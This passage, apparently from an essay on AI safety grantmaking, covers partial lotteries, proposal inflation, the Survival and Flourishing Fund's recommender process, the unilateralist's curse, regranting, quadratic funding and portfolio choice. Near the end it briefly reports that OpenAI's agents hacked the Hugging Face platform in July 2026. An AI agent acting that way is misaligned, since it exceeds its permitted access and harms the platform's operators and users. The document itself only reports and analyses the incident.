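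### Limiting the power of one review

In a partial lottery, a small change in one reviewer's score can still greatly change a proposal's chance of funding. Suppose a funder has two grants for eight proposals. It gives one grant to the top proposal and draws lots between the next two. If one reviewer adds a point to the fourth proposal, it may join the draw, raising its chance from zero to a third. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) tested existing lotteries on reviews from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss foundation in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*. They found that changing one review by a point could change a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

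Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes a proposal's chance of funding rise steadily with its score. Suppose four proposals with scores of 2, 4, 7 and 9 compete for two grants, and each point adds 20 percentage points to a proposal's chance. The funder moves all the chances up or down by the same amount until they total 200%, treating anything below 0% as 0% and anything above 100% as 100%. The chances are then 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. If the second proposal's score rises from 4 to 5, its chance rises to 30% and the third proposal's falls to 70%.

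Goldberg and colleagues recommend this lottery to funders who worry mainly about the influence of any one review, and MERIT to funders who don't trust the numerical scale. For a safety funder with three or four reviews per proposal, the influence of one review seems the bigger worry. This lottery is also much easier to explain to applicants than MERIT.

The two lotteries share some disadvantages. By Adda and Ottaviani's reasoning, a lottery acts like extra noise, so it will attract weaker teams that would have no hope of passing a strict cut-off. Teams could also split one project into two proposals to get two chances, unless the funder allows only one entry per team. A lottery is also a poor way to settle a dispute about whether a project would do harm, so if some reviewers think a proposal is like project E, the cheaper training method, the funder has to resolve that before the draw.

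When a panel argues over two equally good proposals, it chooses partly by chance and then has to invent a reason. A lottery makes the role of chance explicit, though a public body may find that hard to explain to taxpayers. A team that loses the draw at least learns that the reviewers thought its work was good enough to fund. Surveys cited by Goldberg and colleagues suggest that most scientists with PhDs support some use of lotteries.

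### Applicants who inflate their proposals

So far, applicants have chosen only whether to apply, but they can also make a project look better than it is. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) studies a funder whose applicants can, at a cost, raise their apparent merit without improving the work.

Suppose a grant is worth £50,000 to a team, and raising a proposal's score by one point on a ten-point scale takes £10,000 of polishing. If the pass mark is 7, a team that deserves a 6 will spend £10,000 to win £50,000. Even a team that deserves a 3 would gain by spending £40,000. As more teams do this, the pass mark rises, and honest teams have to polish their proposals too.

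But if each point raises a team's chance by only 20 percentage points, it is worth £10,000, exactly what it costs, so no team gains by polishing its proposal. The better project sometimes misses out in the lottery, but projects near the cut-off are similar, so the funder loses little.

Li and Qiu find that the best rule depends on how many applicants can win. When a good share of them can, the funder should randomise around the cut-off and rank strictly elsewhere. When many applicants compete for a single grant, the funder should usually choose the highest scorer, but draw lots among the few at the very top, who would otherwise put a lot of effort into beating near-equals. Rules that leave applicants with a small amount of polishing to do are never the best choice.

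These results depend on the funder caring about both reducing applicants' wasted effort and choosing the best projects. A safety funder has good reason to care about wasted effort, since the people polishing proposals are the ones it wants to do research.

Language models have probably made it cheaper to polish a proposal, which in this model makes written proposals less useful to the funder. If raising a score by one point costs only £1,000, the funder can remove the incentive to polish only by letting each point add no more than 2 percentage points to the chance of funding. A perfect proposal would then have a chance just 20 percentage points higher than a hopeless one, which is close to a lottery among all applicants. The funder would do better to rely on evidence that software can't easily improve, such as earlier results or an interview.

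Making proposals cheaper to write also brings in more applications. In the earlier example with errors of up to 50 points, cutting the cost of applying from £10,000 to £2,500 raises the number of applicants from 463 to 584. The average merit of the winners falls only from 81 to 79. The larger problem is that reviewers have a quarter more proposals to read, and they will make bigger mistakes if they have no more time.

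### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't average its reviewers' scores and fund the top of the list. It gives each reviewer, called a recommender, an imaginary budget. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the organisers of the early alignment prize, has been a recommender three times. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, describes how it works:

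1. A group of trusted "speculation granters" sees the applications first and can send money to any of them immediately.
2. Applications that get at least $10,000 this way enter the main round. Recommenders can add others.
3. Twelve recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation, then discuss their estimates and revise them.
4. Tallinn and any other funders decide how much money each recommender controls.
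5. The recommenders take turns. Each gives $1,000 to whatever they now value most, taking account of what others have given, until the money runs out.

If the recommenders like a speculation granter's choices, the granter gets the money back to give away again, and sometimes gets more. This works like a success payment for reviewers, but it depends on other reviewers' opinions rather than on how the research turns out.

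Because recommenders take turns, an applicant needs one enthusiast rather than general approval. Suppose one project gets ratings of 9, 2 and 2 from three recommenders, while another gets 5 from all three. The second has the higher average, but the first may be somebody's top choice and get money straight away. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this, and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system generally favours projects "that at least one Recommender is excited to fund". To give shared opinion some weight, the fund adds a simulated recommender whose views are the average of everyone's.

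This suits long shots, which tend to divide reviewers. It is riskier for projects that might do harm, because of the unilateralist's curse. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, but doing so doesn't block it. In 2024 two of them disowned a grant to the Charter Cities Institute, but the fund still recommended $119,000.

The recommenders had very little time. In 2024 they had well over 100 applications to evaluate and three or four three-hour meetings, which allowed at most about seven minutes per application. They also worked between meetings, and Mowshowitz, who controlled about $1 million, thinks most of them did substantially more than they had agreed to. He still compares the job to "blitz chess". He read most applications once, looked at some of the links and moved on. For those he investigated further, he usually spent 30 to 60 minutes on the phone.

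Mowshowitz also saw applicants respond to the incentives. After the 2021 round, he wrote that the process rewarded organisations for asking for large sums and telling a clear story with links to credible people. In 2024 many applications did that, and some asked for far more than the organisation had ever spent. He marked down requests that seemed too large. The fund had also changed its software, so a recommender could now value an organisation's first $100,000 highly and the rest at nothing.

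### Backing people the reviewer knows

With so little time, Mowshowitz was most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as a major achievement he could check, or someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it. He admits this favours insiders. He tried to correct for it but doubts he did enough.

Known teams can win most of the money even if the reviewer has no prejudice. Suppose known and unknown teams apply in equal numbers and are equally good on average. The reviewer's best guesses capture 80% of the variation in merit among known teams and 40% among unknown ones, the same figures as for experiments and theory above. If the reviewer funds the best-looking fifth, known teams get 60% of the grants. If the reviewer can fund only one team in twenty, known teams get 78%. This happens because the reviewer can rarely be sure enough that an unknown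 team is exceptional.

Each of these decisions is reasonable on its own, because the known teams at the top are better bets. Over several years, though, the funder keeps learning about people it already knows. Small first grants to unknown teams would give it something to judge them by next time. The speculation grants could have done this in 2024, but an outsider still had to impress one of the granters first.

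*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) goes further in favour of people, arguing that donors should use their local knowledge and give unconditional money to individuals they are confident in. Applying for grants wears researchers down and pushes them towards work that is easy to justify. Mowshowitz has received this kind of support himself, from anonymous donors who pay for his writing.

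Unconditional support makes most sense for theoretical work, where plans often have to change. It makes less sense for a tool like B, whose success depends heavily on whether its design can withstand attackers. A strong record also gives little evidence about whether a project would do harm, as E shows, so even a funder that mainly backs people should ask what they plan to do.

### How far reviewers agree, and whether they are right

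The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published figures give a rough idea of how far its recommenders agree. In 2025 they worked in a main group and two others, one of which gave extra attention to freedom and the other to fairness. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations, of which 33 had money from only one group and nine had money from all three. The freedom group allotted $1.56 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, while the main group allotted it only $46,000.

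These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because recommenders have less reason to support a project once they see that others have supported it. The groups also had different instructions.

The speculation grants allow a slightly better comparison, since two sets of people judged the same organisations. In 2024 the speculation granters had paid out about $4.8 million, and $850,000 of that (18%) exceeded what the main round thought the organisations should get. In 2025 the share was 9%. Some individual gaps were large. In 2024, for example, a laboratory at the Australian National University received a speculation grant of $480,000, while the main round recommended $32,000.

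Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right. Goldberg and colleagues cite several studies from science generally in which review scores poorly predicted a project's later success. Safety funders have an even harder task, because citation counts don't measure whether the work made AI safer. Open Philanthropy found it difficult to judge its early grant to the Future of Life Institute even after seeing the results.

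A funder could estimate the effect of its grants by drawing lots among borderline proposals and, a few years later, comparing the teams that won with those that lost. Since only chance separated the two groups, a large difference in what they went on to do would probably be due to the grant. A fund that made 20 awards a year by lot would need several rounds to detect anything but a very large effect, and it would have to keep in touch with the teams it turned down.

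## Several funders and what a rejection reveals

When one funder turns a team down, the team usually tries another. Teams with the strongest projects stop applying once someone funds them, so the teams still applying tend to have the weakest projects. A funder who chooses among these teams may therefore be choosing from projects that better-informed funders have already turned down.

This is a second form of adverse selection, in which other funders know something that the funder doesn't. Unlike in the first form, the applicant may not know it either. Loans and success payments can't help, because they sort teams by the teams' own beliefs about *p*, so the funder has to find out what the other funders know.

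### How much three rejections matter

Suppose half of all projects are good. Each funder approves 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, and funders make their mistakes independently. If a funder approves a project that nobody else has seen, the chance that it is good is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10), or 78%.

An approval multiplies the odds that a project is good by 70/20 = 3.5. A rejection multiplies them by 30/80 = 0.375, so a few rejections outweigh one approval.

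| Earlier rejections | Chance the project is good | Chance after the new funder approves it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 78% |
| One | 27% | 57% |
| Two | 12% | 33% |
| Three | 5% | 16% |

Whether 16% is too low depends on how much the funder could gain or lose. If a good project does £250,000 of net good and a bad one loses £500,000, the chance that the project is good has to be at least 67%, and a single earlier rejection rules it out. If a good project would do £5 million of net good and a bad one would only waste a grant with a full cost of £750,000, a 13% chance is enough, and the funder should support the project despite all three rejections.

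Funders often don't know how many others have rejected a project. Suppose 1,000 projects are submitted to a new funder first, and another 1,000 go to three other funders before it. About 270 of the second group are still unfunded when they reach the new funder, and 256 of those are bad. The new funder approves about 511 projects, and 70% of them are good. The previously rejected projects make up only 12% of its grants but a third of its bad ones. The easiest precaution is to ask every applicant who else has considered the project.

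### When a rejection means little

The 16% figure assumes that the three funders judged independently, had enough money and wanted the same things. If all three relied on one adviser, their rejections count as one, and the chance goes back up to 57%.

Some AI safety funders share donors and evaluators. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. He is also backing Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share one pool of applications. Mowshowitz has judged applications for both the fund and the platform. A team rejected by all three may therefore have failed to convince only a fairly small group of people.

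Many funders also run out of money before they run out of good projects. The blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that many of the rest had great ideas, but that the programme lacked the money, couldn't evaluate them deeply enough or had conflicts of interest. Suppose a funder judges projects as in the example but can pay for only one in seven of those it approves, chosen at random. It then funds about 6% of applications, as Alexander did, and a rejection from it lowers the 78% only to 76%.

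A funder can make its rejections more informative by publishing the stage at which it rejected each project. The bulletin reports that grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects, ran a $1 million round in 2026 that funded 33 of 581 applications. Reviewers had screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Another funder should treat those endorsed projects very differently from the ones reviewers screened out.

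A funder with different aims may reject a project without judging its quality. If each of the three funders had a 50% chance of dismissing the project unread because it was outside the funder's remit, the chance that the project is good is again 57%. Proposals can also improve after a rejection, so an old rejection should count for less.

### What one fund saw

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linchuan Zhang, 2023) describes cases from Zhang's work as a part-time grantmaker, mostly at the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund supported AI safety and other work on risks to humanity's future until its managers closed it in August 2026. Other funders or private donors later paid for many of the projects Zhang describes.

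The fund needed outside experts to spot some of the problems. One academic proposed what the application called a new line of research. Nobody at the fund knew the field, so Zhang asked around and found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the work was a common line of inquiry. An acquaintance in another applicant's broader field told Zhang the applicant's published work lacked rigour. A third application had endorsements and plenty of buzzwords, but after careful reading the fund's staff couldn't tell how the work differed from capability research.

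Some of Zhang's other reasons concerned the applicant's record. One applicant had taken an earlier grant and produced no results, not even negative ones, and hadn't explained why. Others had produced mediocre results, which Zhang thinks may be the most common reason on his list. He also turned people down after finding credible evidence of misconduct such as plagiarism or faked data.

The last two cases are about the funders themselves. Zhang once began looking into some minor worries about an applicant, then learned that another funder had already paid, apparently without making the same checks. His worries came to nothing, and he gives this as an example of too much caution. In the other case, several donors funded projects because they were confident that the Long-Term Future Fund would also fund them, but more slowly, when it had in fact already rejected some of those projects.

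The post is good evidence that funders hold damaging information that others lack, but it can't show how often this happens. Zhang changed details, merged some cases, and chose cases partly because they were interesting or involved possible harm. He says most rejections happen simply because the expected results don't justify the money.

### Why funders keep quiet

Zhang gives several arguments against publishing the fund's reasons for rejecting an applicant. Often nobody has asked for them, and some of the information came in confidence. Writing them up takes time and can look like an attack on somebody weaker. Applicants might stay away if they feared public criticism, and other funders might copy a highly subjective judgement.

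Scott Alexander suggested in reply that funders could use a private channel to ask one another about applicants. Zhang said he was working on something similar. The fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been comparing notes for about a year, though another commenter said data protection made this hard for most applications. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, thought such checks were worthwhile for grants above roughly $50,000 but took too much time for smaller ones. Manifund had checked with other funders on two of its first 20 or so grants.

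A commenter called Yellow objected that the reasons for not publishing a criticism are also reasons for not sharing it privately, where the applicant can't answer it. Yellow thought that faked data deserves a public statement, but that funders should keep judgements about quality to themselves so that others form their own. Another commenter was uneasy about funders telling one another things they wouldn't tell the applicant.

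Zhang separated what another funder could find out for itself from what it couldn't. He would pass on his view of a report that only his fund had seen, or an expert's warning about a field the other funder doesn't know, but not the fact that a proposal fell below his fund's bar or his opinion of published work in a field the other funder knows. This seems about right, because it shares evidence and leaves the verdict to each funder. It doesn't address the applicant's right to reply, but a funder could mostly fix that by putting the concern to the applicant before sharing it, unless doing so would expose whoever raised it.

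### The most optimistic funder decides

Chen doubted that any of this deserved much effort. He compared safety funding to investing in start-ups, where one enormous success pays for 99 failures, and called it "black swan farming". Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, pointed out that an investor can lose only the money, whereas a safety grant can do damage. Chen replied with two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest are worth about nothing, so funding them all gains 600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding them all loses 1,000 and careful selection matters a great deal.

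Having many funders makes the harmful projects more likely to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants the best for the world and anyone can act alone. Each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error. The project goes ahead if the highest estimate is positive, even when the average estimate is well below zero. If each of *N* people has a chance *m* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that somebody launches it is

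1 − (1 − *m*)ᴺ

Project E, the cheaper training method, would do £1.65 million of net harm. Suppose funders' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation that is also £1.65 million. Each funder then has a 16% chance of thinking that E is worth funding. Even if every funder is careful and unbiased, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is about 50% with four funders and 82% with ten.

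Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the prize. A sensible bidder bids less to allow for this, and a sensible funder can make a similar adjustment by asking what the project is probably worth if every other funder has refused it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the funding threshold for a case where projects are worth nothing on average and their true values vary as much as the errors in funders' estimates. With two funders, each should fund a project only if its own estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four, the threshold is one standard deviation, which would be £1.65 million here.

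Funders who can talk to one another have the simpler options of pooling what they know or voting and accepting the result. If five funders vote on E, the chance that a majority backs it is about 3%, whereas the chance that it gets funded is 58% if any one of them can pay for it alone. Bostrom and colleagues summarise the position of a funder who loses the vote as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that it goes along with the result but doesn't have to change its mind about the project.

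### What deference costs

Because funders decide independently, a good project has several chances to be funded, as does a bad one. The table again uses funders who each approve 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. It adds good but unusual projects, which each funder recognises only 30% of the time. Four funders see every project.

| Rule | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Unusual good projects funded |
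|---|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can pay | 99% | 59% | 76% |
| All defer to the first funder | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| At least two must approve | 92% | 18% | 35% |

Funders who require a second approval support more of the good ordinary projects than a single funder would, and slightly fewer of the bad ones. But they leave unfunded more than half of the unusual projects that independent funders would have supported, and these may include the most valuable safety research.

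Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support conformity, since much progress came from people whose contemporaries would have voted against them. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes the same point against them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies suppressed independent action so strongly that a bias towards it could have helped. Neither reply settles how much AI safety funders should defer to one another today.

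The two dangers call for different rules because they concern different projects. One enthusiastic funder should be free to go ahead if the worst outcome is a wasted grant. But if several informed people think a project would do serious harm, a funder should get a second approval from somebody who has seen their objections. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried something milder in 2026. It asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was disputed, but did not let them block any.

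How much a funder should defer also depends on what others do. In a reply to Zhang, Michael Dickens argued that a funder should defer more in a field where most people investigate for themselves, and less where most people defer.

### Sharing applications and reviews

Grantmaking.ai tries to reduce the duplication. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a public database in which each organisation, project and independent researcher has a profile with its funding needs. Experienced reviewers publish and explain their choices, and others can comment. Applicants no longer have to answer the same questions for five funders, and a new donor can see what experienced grantmakers think. Lightcone Commons imports applications from the site.

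Sharing the facts about a project helps almost everyone, but sharing verdicts can do harm, as the original example shows. Suppose funders consider a project one after another, can see every earlier decision, and pay only if the project is more likely to be good than bad. After one rejection, a funder who likes the project puts the chance that it is good at 57% and pays. After two, a funder who likes it puts that chance at only 33% and refuses. So if the first two funders reject the project, every later funder does too, regardless of its own opinion of the project.

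Economists call this an information cascade. It shuts out good projects that fail to convince the first two funders, which are 9% of the ordinary ones and 49% of the unusual ones. Rejections after the first two contain no information, so a project with ten rejections is no worse a bet than one with two. Funders could avoid much of this by writing down their own opinions before reading anyone else's, and by publishing those opinions as well as their decisions.

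Brooks also acknowledges that poor reviews could steer money to harmful projects, public criticism could hurt people, and applicants could turn the site into a popularity contest. He thinks all of these risks are manageable, but as of April 2026 he had not decided how to handle negative comments. If the site leaves them out, a project that three experts privately consider dangerous will look the same as one that nobody has read.

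### Splitting the cost

Several funders can also share the cost of a project. On *Lightcone Commons*, donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in total. If one donor is giving £30 million and another £10 million, they would pay £375,000 and £125,000 towards a £500,000 project. This makes donors less tempted to wait for somebody else to pay, though a donor can still save money by appearing less keen than it is. Mowshowitz, an evaluator there, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that its founder considers the process imperfect but good enough.

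Partial funding limits a funder's own loss, and a funder can signal its judgment by joining without revealing anything confidential. But if a project can't start without the full amount, any one funder can stop it. In the example, a good project that needs approval from all four funders has only a 24% chance of getting it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic funder now decides. Splitting the cost of E also would not reduce the harm, and a funder with only £125,000 at stake may review the project less closely.

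### Giving other people the money to give away

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who each decide which projects to fund. Manifund credits the idea to the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy that considered it a promising way to find new people and projects. In 2025, the 13 regrantors in Manifund's own programme gave away $2 million.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because they know people and subjects that the professional doesn't. A donor can also recruit regrantors faster than a foundation can hire staff. Its main example is Timaeus, a research group that received its first $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund now values the original stake at $7.6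 million, more than the $5.2 million its regrantors have given away in total.

That figure is a weak measure of success because it counts money raised later rather than research results, and Manifund picked the case because it turned out well. The later money wasn't independent evidence either. Two of the other regrantors funded Timaeus because Evan Hubinger had done so first, according to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*. Manifund also thinks public comments from regrantors probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the example, two independent approvals would raise the chance that a project is good to 92%, but if the second funder only copies the first, the chance stays at 78%.

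Like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, regranting helps unusual work but makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because an applicant needs to convince only one person. If all 13 regrantors considered E, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would want to fund it. A donor could keep most of the benefit by letting regrantors act alone on small, harmless grants and requiring a second opinion when a project could do damage.

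### Matching other people's money

A funder who matches donations pays only if somebody else does, and so relies on the other donor's judgement, much as a funder who subsidises private investors relies on theirs. Jaan Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that other donors put in another $10 million. The condition protects him only if those donors have their own reasons for giving. A one-for-one match halves the price of a project for them, which gives them less reason to check it.

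Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, object that sponsors usually choose matching ratios arbitrarily. Their alternative, quadratic funding, sets the match by how many people contribute as well as how much they give. If the contributions are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

*T* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … )²

The sponsor pays the difference between *T* and what the contributors gave. If one company gives £40,000 to a project, *T* is £40,000 and the sponsor adds nothing. If four companies give £10,000 each, *T* is (4 × 100)² = £160,000, of which the sponsor pays £120,000.

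The formula is meant to remove the incentive to let others pay. When four companies give equal amounts, an extra pound from any one of them raises the total by about £4, so each company keeps giving until the last pound of funding is worth 25p to it. That pound is then worth £1 to the four companies combined, which is the point at which a group should stop spending. The same holds for unequal contributions, because each contributor's share of the last pound is the square root of its contribution divided by the sum of all the square roots, and these shares always add up to one.

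This result holds only if the sponsor can pay every match in full, and Pasquini (2020) notes in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* that the matches due will usually exceed the money available. If the sponsor can pay only a quarter of each match, the four companies' project gets £70,000 instead of £160,000, and an extra pound from one company adds £1.75 instead of £4. The formula also assumes that each matching pound costs £1. With λ = 0.5, as in the earlier examples, it costs £1.50, so using the formula leads to too much spending.

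### Letting AI companies steer public money

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes using quadratic funding for safety research. Governments would charge AI developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the risk of disaster, and some of the fees would go to research. Developers and their research partners would propose projects, developers would contribute to the ones they wanted, and the government would add to those contributions using the quadratic funding formula. Because research that lowered the risk would also lower the fees, Trout expects developers to choose useful projects and thinks the government would need only "minimal vetting".

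The formula is attractive because developers know a great deal about which ideas might work, and it gives them a reason to act on that knowledge.

But a small group of companies can easily collude. Suppose four companies each want £40,000 for a pet project. If each pays for its own, the government adds nothing. If they agree to give £10,000 to each of the four projects, each company still spends £40,000, but every project receives £160,000 and the government pays £480,000. One company could get the same match for its own project by splitting £40,000 among four front organisations. Trout recognises both problems and says the scheme would need basic defences. Fake contributors should be fairly easy to exclude when the government licenses only a handful of developers. Collusion is harder to prove, because four companies that support one another's projects may simply agree about what is important.

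The larger problem is that the formula allocates money only according to what the contributors want. C, the theoretical result, would be worth £5 million to the public if it succeeded, but if no company expects to gain from it, no company contributes and there is nothing to match. E would make every company's training cheaper. If four companies gave it £31,250 each, it would receive its full £500,000, and the public would pay £375,000 towards a project that leaves the public worse off.

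Trout's fees are supposed to prevent this, since companies that made AI more dangerous would pay more. That works only if the surveyed experts notice the danger and trace it to the right cause. Because the fees are charged on training runs, a company might also pay little for a method that mainly helped its rivals build more dangerous models. Trout calls for more tests of both the survey and the funding formula. Until some have been done, a government would be wiser to remove projects like E before companies see the list, and to keep a separate budget for work like C that no company wants to pay for.

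## Choosing a portfolio under a fixed budget

The calculations so far mostly test whether a single project is worth its full cost. A funder with a fixed budget has a harder choice, because it may not have enough money for every worthwhile project and the value of one grant can depend on which others it makes.

### Value per pound, and projects that don't fit

The usual rule is to rank projects by how much value a grant would add per pound and fund them from the top until the money runs out. The added value excludes what would have happened without the grant, so funding a project worth £9 million that has a two-in-three chance of going ahead anyway adds only £3 million on average.

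Suppose a funder has £10 million and three projects to choose from.

| Project | Cost | Added value | Value per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £6 million | £12 million | £2.00 |
| Y | £5 million | £9 million | £1.80 |
| Z | £5 million | £9 million | £1.80 |

X has the best ratio, so a funder following the rule selects it. The remaining £4 million isn't enough for Y or Z, so the funder ends up with £12 million of value. Funding Y and Z instead would have produced £18 million.

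The rule would work if the funder could buy a share of a project and get the same share of its value. The funder would then choose X and four-fifths of Y, for £19.2 million. But research often doesn't divide like that. Four-fifths of Y's budget might pay for the whole team but not for the computing power its main experiment needs.

Funding projects in order of value per pound falls short of the best possible set by no more than the value of the first project that doesn't fit. The Alignment Project made 60 awards, so a fund like that would lose at most about one award's worth of research. A foundation that gives $160 million to a single organisation can lose much more. With 20 large projects, a computer can check all of the roughly one million possible combinations in seconds. But the values are guesses, so searching for the perfect set is hardly worthwhile when the best few are close in value.

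The funder should also consider what else it could do with the £4 million left over after funding X. If it could get more than £1.50 of value per pound from that money, by saving it for next year or making small grants, X is the better choice after all. It could also ask another funder for £1 million and pay for both X and Y, which together are worth £21 million.

### Several attempts at one problem

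Suppose three teams are working on different ways to detect that a model is deceiving its users. Each has a 30% chance of success, and one working method is enough. If their outcomes are independent, all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so there is a 66% chance that at least one works.

Now suppose that all three methods assume that deception leaves a recognisable trace inside the model. If this assumption has a 30% chance of being true, and all three methods work if it is true and fail if it is false, the chance that at least one works is only 30%. The second and third grants do not raise that chance.

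Most real cases are probably in between. For example, the assumption might have a 50% chance of being true, and if it is true, each method might have an independent 60% chance of working. Each team still has a 30% chance overall.

| Teams funded | Independent | Partly shared risk | Succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| Three | 66% | 47% | 30% |

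If a working detector is worth £10 million, a funder who values the teams separately will value each at £3 million and all three at £9 million. The true total is £6.6 million, £4.7 million or £3 million, depending on the column. In the middle column, the third team adds only £480,000. If each team costs £1 million, the funder should fund only two, although any one of the three would be a good grant by itself.

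The value of adding one more attempt is

*V* × P(all the others fail) × P(this one works, given that the others failed)

where *V* is the value of solving the problem. The last factor is the reason to fund diverse approaches. In the middle column, a second team has only a 17% chance of working if the first has failed, because the failure suggests that the assumption is false. An unrelated approach keeps its full chance. The funder should therefore prefer an unrelated approach with an 18% chance to a second team with a 30% chance.

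Many real approaches share an assumption of this kind. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications for technical research in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it wrote that many techniques might help make the first transformative AI systems safe, but that most of them rely on the AI "being unable to completely outsmart us". If an AI can do that, dozens of a funder's projects could fail for the same reason.

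### When spreading the money is a mistake

Diversity helps when one success is enough, but it can do harm when several things have to work together. Suppose that making a model safe requires both a way to detect bad behaviour and a way to stop it, and that each attempt at either has an independent 30% chance of succeeding. The funder can afford four grants.

| Use of the four grants | Chance of a complete solution |
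|---|---|
| One part of each of four incompatible systems | 0% |
| Both parts of two incompatible systems | 17% |
| Two attempts at each part of one system | 26% |

The first plan is the most diverse but achieves nothing. In the second plan, a working detector is useless if the method of stopping the model that it is paired with fails. The last plan does best because either detector can be combined with either method of stopping the model.

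Shared assumptions also help here. Two independent parts have a 9% chance of both working. If they share the risk described earlier, with a 50% chance that the assumption holds and a 60% chance that each part works if it does, the chance that both work is 18%.

Spreading the money is also a mistake when the alternatives are much worse. In the middle column of the detector example, a third team adds 4.8 percentage points. An unrelated approach needs at least an 8.3% chance of success to add as much. An idea with a 3% chance would add less than the third team, so it shouldn't get the third grant just because nobody else is trying it.

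All this requires the funder to know which projects share an assumption, but applicants rarely volunteer their assumptions. The funder could ask every team what would have to be true about AI for its method to work, then compare the answers before choosing.

### Accepting many failures

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few very large successes will outweigh the failures. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says in *Our grantmaking process* that this makes it look less like typical philanthropy and more like a hedge fund or a venture capital firm. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave a similar reason for its early interest in AI safety, describing it as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

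The argument has four premises:

1. A few projects are worth far more than all the others.
2. The funder can't pick out those few in advance, but it can find a group of projects that is likely to contain some of them.
3. A failed project costs no more than its grant.
4. The funder can keep going through a long run of failures.

If they hold, the funder should choose the projects with the highest expected value, even if nearly all of them will fail.

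Suppose a funder with £10 million can make 20 grants of £500,000. It could fund safe projects that are each certain to be worth £1 million, for a total of £20 million. Or it could fund independent long shots, each with a 5% chance of being worth £40 million, for an expected total of £40 million. The long shots are worth twice as much on average, but there is a 36% chance that all 20 fail. With 60 long shots, that chance falls to 5%. Small funds don't necessarily need to avoid long shots, because what matters to the public is how the whole field does, and three funds with 20 long shots each have the same chance of total failure as one fund with 60. But a small fund may struggle to survive 20 failures, since its donors may leave.

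The third premise fails for projects like E, the cheaper training method, where success itself does the damage.

Critics of this approach worry that it excuses poor selection, because a funder that expects 19 grants in 20 to fail can explain away almost any record. A second fund with worse judgement might pick long shots that have only a 1% chance of success. Each £500,000 grant would then be worth £400,000 on average, so the fund would be wasting money. The chance that all 20 of its grants fail is 82%, compared with 36% for the good fund, so twenty failures in a row only slightly more than double the odds that a fund is the bad one. Sixty failures in a row would multiply those odds by 12, but most funders would need years to make that many grants and learn the results.

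This objection seems right about accountability, but it doesn't refute the argument for long shots. It is a reason to judge the funder on results that come sooner. When it makes a grant, the funder can write down the odds that the team will have a working prototype in a year, or that an independent group will reproduce the first result. These events are common enough that within a year or two it can check whether its 60% predictions come true about 60% of the time. Bad predictions about prototypes would be a reason to doubt that it can tell a 5% chance of a breakthrough from a 1% chance, though good ones wouldn't prove that it can.

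A single success is weaker evidence of a well-chosen portfolio than it looks. Berger says that Coefficient Giving's early bets on AI "have aged really well". One example is Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to analyse how they had done it. Berger says that an organisation like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and he is probably right. But people noticed this grant because it succeeded, and a fair test would compare the results of all the early bets with what they cost.

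### How two funders divide their money

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call, in grants typically ranging from $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas in five groups, marking some as favourites and setting a high bar for others.

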